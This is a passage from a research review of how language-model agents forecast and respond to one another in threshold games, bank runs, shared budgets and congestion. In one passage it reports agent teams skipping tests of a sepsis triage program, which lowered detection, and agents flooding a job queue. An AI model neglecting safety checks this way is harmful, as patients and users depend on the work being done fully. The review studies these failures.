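These failures seem hard to reconcile with a theorem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026). Under the theorem, agents without special training will eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium if they learn from each other's actions and respond well to what they learn.

The theorem applies to games that repeat indefinitely, with every action visible to every player. It excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, but it allows the two-player stag hunt. It also requires two things of each "reasonably reasoning" agent:

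- The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and its starting beliefs don't rule out anything that could actually happen in the game.
- The agent's strategy eventually becomes almost a best response to its forecast of how the others will play from then on.

Under these conditions, the agents' forecasts become accurate for the situations they reach. Since their strategies are almost best responses to those forecasts, no agent can gain much by changing strategy. With probability 1, play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

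Kang lets an agent pick one of the strategies the others might be using at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each is, and best-respond to that one instead of weighing up all of them. Suppose an agent in a two-player stag hunt thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner always chooses Stag and a 10% chance that it always chooses Hare. It will best-respond to the first possibility 90% of the time and to the second 10%. The expected loss is at most the probability that two such random picks differ, which is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This bound approaches zero as the agent becomes more certain.

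The theorem doesn't determine how long this takes or which equilibrium the agents will reach. It is consistent with a group hunting stag or hunting hare forever, and the hare hunters see nothing that gives them a reason to revise their forecasts.

The theorem also doesn't prove that language models meet its conditions. Kang cites other research suggesting that models learn from their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way. The paper's experiments used one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, in five games, none of them a stag hunt. In the version designed to meet the theorem's conditions, the model chose from a list of strategies its opponent might be using, and a separate procedure then calculated a response.

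The two adaptive agents that earned nothing show why the condition on starting beliefs matters. Each assumed that its partner reasoned at a fixed depth of 0, 1 or 2, but its partner was also adapting. Neither agent's starting beliefs included that possibility, so no amount of updating could lead either one to the right explanation.

### Why models can adapt both well and badly

Part of the difference between the good and bad results comes from which models were tested. GPT-5 adapted well to its opponents in rock-paper-scissors, but Maini and colleagues didn't test it in their number game. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of DeepSeek, which also earned less than people against Sohail and colleagues' computer opponents, even when prompted to predict first. Newer models might do better in the number game.

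The tasks also differ in what a player can learn. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 saw each move by one opponent whose rule stayed the same. In the number game, an agent saw only the group's total error while up to 16 others changed their numbers at the same time, so it couldn't tell who had caused the error or who would correct it. Scripted partners in a collective-risk dilemma would make learning easier, as GPT-5's opponents did.

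An unchanged forecast doesn't always mean a model has failed to learn. Copies of a model that contribute steadily, as in Teo's study, or that always choose Stag, give each other no reason to revise their forecasts. To test whether they can revise them, an experimenter has to change what the others do and ask for a new forecast.

Finally, agents can each respond sensibly to the evidence and still do badly as a group. Suppose five copies play the public goods game that needs three payments. Each starts with a forecast of 0.5 and a prior strength of 2, and updates with the formula above, counting all the choices it has seen so far. In the first round, each has a good chance of being pivotal, so all five pay. Each then sees that the other four paid and raises its forecast to 0.83. The chance of being pivotal is now only about 0.12, below the 0.2 that would justify paying, so nobody pays in the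 second round. The forecast falls back to 0.5, and all five pay again in the third. The copies continue this way, with all five paying in some rounds and none in others, so the group never makes exactly the three payments it needs.

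## Whether models act on their forecasts

The copies in the last example always chose the best response to their forecasts. A real model may not, and we can't tell from a poor choice alone what went wrong. Suppose a model plays the five-player stag hunt that needs four hunters, and each of the others will choose Stag with probability 0.7. Stag then has an expected payoff of 2.61 and Hare has a payoff of 2, but the model chooses Hare. It may have forecast too low a probability, such as 0.5, which would make Hare the better choice. It may have forecast 0.7 but worked out the wrong best response. Or it may have chosen Hare out of habit, without using a forecast or comparing payoffs.

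An experimenter could separate these failures by asking a model for its forecast, then for the better option given that forecast, and comparing both answers with the model's choice. Researchers do not appear to have done all of this in a threshold game. Huynh and colleagues come closest with their collective-risk dilemma, but they asked models about payoffs, not about partners. Two other studies compare beliefs with choices in games without a threshold.

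### The same contribution at almost every risk

In this dilemma, six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 a round for ten rounds. If their total falls short of 120, they lose what they have left with probability p. Each player keeps 20 for certain if everyone pays an equal share of 20, and 40(1 − p) on average if nobody pays. Meeting the target is therefore worthwhile only if 20 ≥ 40(1 − p), so p must be at least 1/2.

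Huynh and colleagues had six copies of each of five models play ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. The table's last column shows how far average earnings fell below the most a group could earn.

| Model | Paid at risk 0 | Paid at risk 0.1 | Paid at risk 0.9 | Games reaching the target at positive risk (of 100) | Possible earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 100 | 26% |
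| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 77 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100 | 80% |

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk, but Grok contributed far more. Its groups usually reached the target of 120 by round seven, and each agent then contributed another 13 units on average with no further benefit. Grok contributed more at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.1, but this difference nearly disappeared when the researchers ran the same prompt again.

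A wrong forecast can't explain the payments at low risk. If the risk is p, a player who pays nothing earns at least 40(1 − p) on average, whatever the others do. Below a risk of 1/2, that is more than the 20 left to a player who has paid an equal share. At a risk of 0.1, a player who wants the highest average earnings has no reason to pay more than 4 units in total, whatever it expects the others to do. Concern for the group doesn't justify paying more either, because the group as a whole also earns most when nobody pays.

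Above 1/2, a model that expects the others to contribute their equal shares does best by contributing its own. Equal contributions could therefore result from a good forecast, a correct calculation or a habit.

### Risk aversion, the goal and the equal split

A cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Huynh and colleagues calculate how cautious the player must be, using a standard formula that values w units at w^(1−γ)/(1−γ). A player with γ = 0 cares only about average earnings, and a higher γ means more dislike of risk. At a risk of 0.1, the player prefers the certain 20 if γ is at least 0.85. At γ = 0.85, the player values 40 units only about 11% more than 20, and a 10% chance of ending with nothing cancels out that gain. That is strong risk aversion, but it could account for the flat contributions at every positive risk.

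This explanation can't account for the contributions at zero risk. There, contributing reduces the amount a player is certain to keep from 40 to 20 and helps nobody, but every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed.

They may have taken reaching the target to be their task. The basic prompt told players that the group "must" reach it and never mentioned what each player was trying to achieve. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones made little difference at zero risk. The researchers then added a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered:

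| Average paid with neutral wording | Risk 0, no goal stated | Risk 0, goal stated | Risk 0.1, goal stated | Risk 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini behaved like very risk-averse players, contributing almost nothing at zero risk and a full share at a risk of 0.1. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. At a risk of 0.1, Luna still contributed 7.7 units, more than any forecast could justify on average earnings, and none of its groups reached the target at that risk level.

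So some of the apparent failure to respond to incentives came from a prompt that left the incentives unclear. The researchers tested only one wording of the goal, and only in games among copies of the same model. They also didn't tell players to maximise the group's earnings, so it's unclear whether the models responded to having a clear goal or specifically to a selfish one.

Another explanation is that the equal split, 2 units per player per round, is a focal point. Removing the prompt's two hints at it didn't lower any model's contributions. Gemini still almost always contributed 2 in every round, an amount it could calculate from the target. The hints seem to have held down Qwen's and Grok's contributions, since Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.8 without them and Grok's rose to the full 40. Qwen's groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, but their average earnings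 fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

An equal split is a sensible focal point at high risk, since a player who expects the others to pay an equal share should do the same. At low risk, the equal split may explain why a model that has decided to contribute pays 20, but not why the model contributes at all.

### Right answers about payoffs, unchanged play

In another 150 games, Huynh and colleagues questioned one agent per group in rounds 1, 5 and 10. They put each question to the model separately and kept the answers out of the game. All five models correctly answered every question about the rules. The harder question was which plan gives more cash on average: paying 2 in every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it.

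Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 84% and Grok 46%. The first three nearly always said that paying nothing was better at a risk of 0.1, and mostly said the opposite at 0.9. But the agents that gave these answers paid almost the same amount at both risks, averaging 20.1 units at 0.1 and 20.3 at 0.9. Qwen said at every risk that paying nothing was better, but paid 18 units each time.

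The models may have failed to act on a payoff comparison they had already made, or they may not have made it until a question required it, since the game prompt asked only for a contribution. In the second case, having an agent calculate first might be enough to change its play. The researchers note that a very risk-averse player could answer the questions about averages correctly and still contribute.

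The question also specified the group's outcome, so the models could answer it without forecasting what the other players would do. A player can know that reaching the target is better at a risk of 0.9 and still be right to pay nothing if it expects the other five to pay only 80 units in total. To find out whether the models' contributions followed from their forecasts, the researchers would have had to ask the models how much the other five would pay by the end.

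### Partners that follow a script

In another 1,000 games, the right forecast was easier to reach. One model played with five scripted partners that always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4, or copied the group's average, which in practice meant contributing 2. The prompt didn't mention the scripts, but it listed every earlier contribution.

The model's best response is to pay nothing if its partners always pay 0, because it can't reach 120 alone, or if they always pay 4, because they reach it without the model. Partners who always pay 2 contribute 100 units in total, so the model should add 20 if the risk is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. At exactly 1/2, the two choices are equally good.

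The models chose a best response in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and they paid 20 in all 186. Paying 20 was a best response in 300 games. In the other 700, the only best response was to pay nothing, which no model ever did.

A model that doesn't yet know its partners could have good reasons to contribute early, so payments made after the outcome is certain are better evidence of a mistake. With partners who pay 0, the target usually becomes unreachable after round six, even if everyone then pays the maximum. The table shows the average units paid per game before and after that point, or before and after the group reached 120.

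| Model | Before, partners pay 0 | Before, partners pay 4 | After, partners pay 0 | After, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

No forecast can justify the later payments by Qwen and Grok. The prompt didn't show the running total, so they may have wasted some of this money through arithmetic errors.

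The study's best sign that a model was using a forecast is GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour with partners who always pay 4. It stopped paying long before the group reached 120, which makes sense only for a player who expects the others to keep paying. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped once the target had been met, which requires only adding up past payments. GPT-5.6 Luna also paid 10.5 units when playing with five copies of Grok and about 19 with five copies of another model. But a simple rule of paying less when others pay more could produce the same behaviour.

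### Leaving the last payment to someone else

Relying on others to contribute can fail when the others are copies of the same model. If a group has exactly 108 units before the last round, all six players must contribute their usual 2 to reach the target. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing in only 2% of such cases. When the group had between 110 and 118 units, so that the other five could reach the target by contributing 2 each, it contributed nothing 53% of the time. As a result, groups of Luna copies reached the target in only 27% of the 26 games in which they had more than 108 units, compared with 92% of the 99 games in which they had exactly 108.

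Paying nothing is the best response if the others are certain to pay, but a small doubt can make paying the better choice. Suppose the risk is 0.9, the group has 110 units, a player has 22 left, and each of the others will independently pay 2 with probability r and otherwise nothing. The player should then pay nothing only if r is above about 0.98 or below about 0.15. In the second case, the group will almost certainly fail even if the player pays 4. GPT-5.6 Luna may have been overconfident that its copies would pay, or it may have forecast their choices reasonably but ignored how much it could lose if the forecast was wrong. Asking the model to estimate r would help distinguish these explanations.

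Qwen's failure was more regular. When it played with copies of itself, 99% of its contributions in the first nine rounds were 2 units, but 95% of its agents contributed nothing in the last round. If every agent had repeated its previous contribution in that round, every group would have reached the target.

Each copy's last move was a best response, because one payment couldn't get the group to the threshold when nearly everyone else paid nothing. But a player who foresaw this collapse should have kept its money from the start. Qwen also skipped the last payment in 47 of 50 games with partners who always paid 2, leaving the group exactly 2 units short. Across all the games with the basic prompt, it skipped the last payment equally often whether or not the group needed it. These results fit a habit tied to the final round better than they fit a forecast.

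In mixed groups, Qwen's habit of contributing 0 in the last round hurt models that didn't share it. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Of the 385 mixed groups that failed, 323 included Qwen. If Qwen had contributed 2 each time it contributed 0 in the last round, and all other moves had stayed the same, 298 of those 323 groups would have reached the target.

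Gemini's agents had little warning, since a Qwen agent's record typically showed nine payments of 2. But a good forecaster would still have been somewhat unsure. With a prior of 0.5 and a prior strength of 2, nine payments in nine rounds give a forecast of 0.91 for each partner. At a risk of 0.9, with 108 units in the pool and 22 of its own left, a player with that forecast expects to keep 16.9 units if it pays 4 and 13.2 if it pays 2. The extra 2 units make up the shortfall if one partner pays nothing. Claude tended to pay slightly more than its share, and groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in all 30 games.

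### Beliefs read from internal activity

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared models' choices with two measures of their beliefs. The first was the models' answers when asked about their beliefs. The second came from their internal activity, the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes a prompt.

To read a belief from this activity, the researchers recorded it just before the model named its action. They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each recorded number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict something the model wasn't shown directly, such as how often its opponent chose each option. They tested the probe on games they hadn't used to fit it.

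The main models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They played a simplified poker game, a word game with a hidden impostor, and two-option games against an opponent that chose with fixed probabilities. In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the models' stated beliefs. A model's stated forecast may therefore understate what it has learned from a game.

The models made poor use of their beliefs about their opponents. In the two-option games, a best response to the belief the probe read would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure counts even tiny gains, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between choosing at random and best-responding to the opponent's true probabilities. Acting on the probe's reading would have closed about 96% of the remaining gap. The models also failed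 to make full use of the beliefs they stated, so inaccurate forecasts account for little of the loss in these games.

One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave option A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the probe's reading, but they gave option B much less when B was the best response. Listing B first didn't remove the preference, so it came from the letter rather than the position. In a stag hunt with lettered options, a researcher could easily mistake a preference like this for optimism or pessimism about the other players.

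The researchers also tried changing the model's beliefs directly by shifting its internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. They then checked whether the model's choices moved toward those it would make against that opponent. In the two-option games, the choices did so in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%, so the information had some influence on choices, but not much.

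Sobotka and colleagues fitted the probe to the true answers, so it shows that the information was available inside the model, not that the model treated it as a forecast. Probing internal activity added least for the opponent's probabilities, which are the belief closest to a forecast in a threshold game. For these, a probe fitted to the raw game history did almost as well, which is unsurprising because a simple count of past moves gives a good estimate.

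A model that chooses well may not have accurate beliefs about its opponent. In one version of the two-option games, the opponent could be one of two types with different payoffs. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, although the opponent's type was harder to read from its internal activity than in easier versions. It may have based its choice directly on the history and payoffs, without inferring the opponent's type.

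The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which gave them little chance to calculate. Newer models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and choices mostly disappeared in games with two options but returned in games with three.

### Beliefs read from written reasoning

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a model's beliefs and choices as it reasoned. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 in a 30-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model played 50 games against each of five kinds of scripted opponent and saw up to ten previous rounds.

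After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer. The table compares these probabilities before the first sentence and after the last. "Tit for tat" copies the model's previous move, and "grim" cooperates until the model defects, then always defects.

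| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The row for opponents who always defect shows a gap between belief and choice, and shows reasoning closing it. Before reasoning, the model usually identified the opponent but gave the right response, defection, a probability of only 34%. Afterwards it gave it 94%. (Its early answers may partly have been default guesses, since it recognised hardly any cooperative or random opponents at that stage.)

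Against random opponents, the model usually made the best move without identifying them. Defection is the best move against anyone who won't react, so a player can choose it for the wrong reason. In a stag hunt, a wrong forecast is more likely to lead to a bad move.

Reasoning made play worse against tit for tat, where the best move is to cooperate. In 95% of the rounds in which the model misidentified its opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. The mistake was partly understandable because, after ten rounds of mutual defection, an opponent who copies the model looks just like one who always defects. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once, but it had no reason to try while it believed the opponent would always defect. Similarly, players who hunt hare in a stag hunt never see evidence that the others would hunt stag.

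The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of move. The belief reached its final value 40% of the way through the reasoning against opponents who always cooperate, and 88% of the way through against tit for tat. The choice generally settled about 98% of the way through. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in choice better than changes in choice predicted later changes in belief. This fits a model that forecasts first and then responds, but the order alone doesn't prove that the belief caused the choice.

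Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether sentences in the model's text mattered by removing them one at a time and measuring how the model's predictions for the later text changed. In one game, removing a sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation affected the later sentences in which the model decided what type of opponent it faced. This test gives better evidence of influence than the text alone, though it measures effects on later wording as well as on the decision.

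The researchers also looked for ideas that the model didn't write down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a layer's activity makes the model more likely to produce later. In one round against tit for tat, it detected "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it. In 74% of rounds, the lens detected words about exploitation that never appeared in the written reasoning. So the written reasoning may leave out a consideration that affects the forecast. But detecting a word doesn't show that the model relied on it, and the researchers chose which groups of words to track.

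Another weakness is that the question about opponents included a list of five types, which may have led the model to answers it wouldn't have given otherwise. The results also come from one fairly small model and opponents that never learn.

### Predicting before choosing

If models often choose without using what they can predict, asking them to predict first might help. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that this helped GPT-4 in the turn-taking game, but that model is now several generations old. Sohail and colleagues also found gains for DeepSeek and Gemini, but those gains came without accurate predictions.

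Sobotka and colleagues took the belief that their probe had read from the model, added it to the prompt, and asked the model to choose again. This changed its choices considerably and reduced its preference for the letter A, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. Because the beliefs came from a probe, the result may not hold for forecasts that a model writes itself.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues prompted the model to think about what its opponent was likely to do. Most of the model's choices improved as it reasoned, but its choices against tit for tat got worse, so asking a model to predict can also lead it to act on a wrong prediction. The researchers didn't test a prompt without this request, so they can't say how much it contributed.

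No one appears to have published a test of this prompt on current frontier models in a threshold game. A good test would score both the predictions and the choices. It would also include a control group of models that write the same amount about something irrelevant, because longer reasoning or less repetition could also produce a gain.

A study should also give some models a forecast, to check whether they can use one. In the five-player stag hunt that needs four hunters, a model should choose Hare if each of the others has a 0.5 chance of choosing Stag, and Stag if the chance is 0.7. A model could pass that test just by becoming more cooperative as the others do. In the public goods game with five players, a threshold of three, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, it should contribute if each of the others has a 0.5 chance of contributing, and keep its money if the chance is 0.9. A model that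 passes both tests is probably working out how the forecast affects its own payoff.

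## Consequences for systems of many agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams or give each user their own agent. When these agents share a task or a resource, the group can fail even if each agent acts sensibly for its own user. Each agent's forecast of what the others will choose matters most when the task is a threshold game.

### Real tasks with a threshold

A joint migration to a new standard is a stag hunt. An agent that switches to a new message format can no longer reach partners that use the old one, so switching benefits it only if enough of them switch too. A quorum decision can be a threshold public goods game. If a software update needs approval from three of five agents, and each approval requires a review that takes effort, everyone gets the update once three agents have done the reviews. A shared computing budget has the same structure if it runs out for everyone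 unless enough agents reduce their requests.

Withdrawals from a bank or fund are another example. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), language models played fifteen depositors who could withdraw in any of twelve rounds. Withdrawing paid 1 per unit deposited, and staying to the end paid 1.114 if the bank survived. The bank sold assets at a loss to pay those who left, and it failed once they had taken out more than about 8.5 of its 15 units. If it failed after nine units had gone, each remaining unit was worth about 0.82. If the game is simplified to a single decision, staying is worthwhile when the bank has at least a 61% chance of surviving.

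The bank failed in 77% of games among copies of the same model. It failed every time with four of the seven models and never with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent gave the probability that it would withdraw, but not how many others it expected to withdraw. So we can't tell how many of these failures came from pessimistic forecasts and how many from caution.

With some shared resources, agents do better by choosing differently, because too many users cause congestion. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had nine agents each send a job to one of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller could process two. When all nine agents saw that the larger server had recovered from a failure, agents using four of the five models sent nearly every job there. These groups completed about six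 jobs, but could have completed eight by sending seven to the larger server and two to the smaller.

Expecting many others to choose an option has opposite effects in these two kinds of task. It gives an agent a reason to avoid a server, but a reason to join a migration to a new standard. A single task can involve both problems, for example when agents must stay within a shared budget and also avoid submitting their jobs at the same moment.

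### When agents choose alike

Suppose each of five agents chooses Stag with probability 0.8. The group's chance of success depends on whether they choose independently or always make the same choice, as copies of one model might:

| Stags needed, of five | Success with independent choices | Success with identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% |
| 4 | 74% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% |

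Similarity between agents makes a group more likely to succeed when the threshold is high and less likely when it is low. Whether a threshold is high depends on how willing the agents are to choose Stag. If each agent chooses Stag with probability 0.3, a group of five that needs three Stags succeeds 16% of the time when the agents choose independently and 30% of the time when they all make the same choice.

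Success rates don't fully determine what the agents earn. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 2, identical agents never fail when they hunt stag, and earn 3.6 each on average. At a threshold of three, independent agents succeed more often but earn slightly less, 3.51, because some of them hunt hare while the others succeed at hunting stag. Similarity does more harm when success benefits everyone, including agents who didn't contribute. In the public goods game with a threshold of three, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, agents who each contribute with probability 0.8 earn an average of 7.8 if they choose independently and 6.4 if they choose alike.

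In practice, copies of a model often give the same answer, but not always. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

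Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes effects this similarity can have. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game together named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents who could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

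These results describe outcomes and don't show what the agents predicted others would do. An agent might flood a queue because it expects the others to do so, or because it hasn't considered them at all. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, since they will have different instructions and histories and won't all run on the same model.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

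Some jobs need only one volunteer. If nine agents write a program together, any one of them can test it for the benefit of all. This is a threshold public goods game with a threshold of one. If each agent gains 10 when the program is tested, and an agent that runs the test loses 2, an agent should leave the test to the others if it expects each of them to run it with a probability above about 0.18.

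Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams often neglect this kind of work. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch nearly every case and keep costs low. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

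The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less need to act because others could. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or to try to fix a problem they noticed. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for a single agent than for a team. This gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In a second task, recommending news articles, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

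The agents may have expected someone else to run the test, or they may simply have kept to their own part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't ask them what they expected, so the study is evidence about the agents' behaviour and its outcomes, not about their forecasts.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Teams of separate agents reached 30% when the agents could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

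Paliskara and colleagues found that as teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with agents leaving the work to others, but the researchers didn't record what agents expected others to do. The task also depended more on deciding whose jobs came first than on reaching a threshold.

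### Telling agents about each other

Telling agents who the others are seems to be a weak remedy. Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were facing an identical copy or another person. The models discussed this information in their reasoning, but it had little effect on how often their answers matched. Telling models that they were playing themselves had inconsistent effects in the public goods games by Long and Teplica.

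Information about other agents can even make agreement less likely. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of small Qwen3 models to agree on a number. A game ended when at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, and the group succeeded if every agent then held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. Only 41.6% of groups succeeded, although none contained a faulty agent. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered the success rate of the larger of the models tested from 75% to 59%.

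Giving agents different information can help in congestion. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. With different numbers, nine copies of GPT-6.1 Sol spread out and completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6 without numbers and 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Different numbers also helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not Claude Haiku 5.5. In a threshold public goods game, they might help agents work out which of them should contribute, but this seems to be untested.

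Publishing a forecast of how many agents will take part can change the behaviour it predicts. In a stag hunt, the forecast can come true because everyone who trusts it moves toward Stag or toward Hare accordingly. In the five-player public goods game that needs three payments, players who read that each of the others will pay with probability 0.9 should all keep their money, which can make the forecast wrong.

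Researchers do not appear to have tested a published forecast of participation in a threshold game. The closest evidence comes from a study of road congestion. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two roads. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of agents ended up on one road, and the average trip took 95 minutes.

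This experiment is more relevant to forecasts than most of the others because the agents gave reasons for their choices. In one run, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding them. The expected rush to the emptier road never came, yet agents were still avoiding that road after 100 rounds. Groups of people who saw the same warning stayed close to an even split.

A published count of actual choices may be more useful than a forecast, but the count has to be accurate. In the stag hunts by Liu and colleagues, agents also responded to false reports.

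### Binding commitments

A commitment that an agent can't break leaves the others with fewer choices to forecast. In the five-player hunt that needs four Stags, the cut-off belief is 0.61. If two players have visibly committed to Stag, each of the other three needs only one of the remaining two to join, and the cut-off falls to 0.29.

Fu and colleagues tested commitments in the bank and in two other settings. In one, eight lenders could renew their loans to a borrower or demand repayment. In the other, a project launched only if 14 of 15 backers pledged money, and backers got their money back if it didn't. Agents could commit in return for payment, without payment when the bank, borrower or founder asked them to, or by forming a coalition among themselves. The table shows how often each group succeeded in 35 games, five with each of seven models.

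| Outcome | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid, on request | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repays everyone | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project launches | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

This is the best evidence for any remedy in an actual threshold game. Some of the improvement is mechanical, because committed money can't leave the bank. But depositors who hadn't committed were also less inclined to withdraw. Their average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% when there was a coalition, but rose toward 53% in games without commitments. They may have expected fewer of the others to withdraw, or just seen that the bank was in better shape. Commitments also gave agents more recent information, which may have helped on its own.

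No type of commitment worked for every model. Coalitions saved the bank in all five games with Claude Sonnet 5, but in none with GPT-5.6 Terra. With Sonnet, projects launched only when backers were paid to commit.

### Coordinators

A coordinator can decide who does what, so the other agents don't have to guess. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues had the project manager put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program. Teams with this safety lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the improvement was 32 points. A group chat helped less reliably, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help.

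In teams that shared a computing budget, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own also improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone.

In other settings, a simpler rule worked as well as a lead or better. When agents merged code before a deadline, Claude Opus 5 did about as well without a lead if every agent knew the order of priority. When agents placed group orders and bookings, allowing only a lead to check out helped no more than running the task again. Runs often failed because an agent checked out before reading a message about what another user wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus, 73% of them succeeded, compared with 45% when rerun without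 the rule.

A coordinator could name the three agents who should contribute in a five-player public goods game, which would remove the conflict over who gets to free-ride. None of these studies tested this. The approach would work only if the agents followed the coordinator's instructions, and agents that serve different users may have no coordinator they all accept.

### A margin above the threshold

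A group can also include more agents than it needs. Suppose a hunt needs four Stags and each agent independently chooses Stag with probability 0.8. The chance of success is 74% with five agents, 90% with six and 97% with seven. If the agents always choose alike, the chance is 80% regardless of group size. Extra copies of one model therefore give little protection against a mistake that all of them make.

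The crowdfunding games provide some evidence that a margin helps. Without commitments, Qwen 3.8 Flash launched the project in all five games when it needed 12 of the 15 backers, in three when it needed 14, and in none when it needed all 15. But Fu and colleagues also made pledging less rewarding as they raised the target, so the margin may not explain the whole difference. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't launch the project at any of the three targets.

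A margin can also lead agents to free-ride when those who don't contribute benefit too. This seems to have happened with copies of GPT-5.6 Luna in the last round of the collective-risk dilemma.

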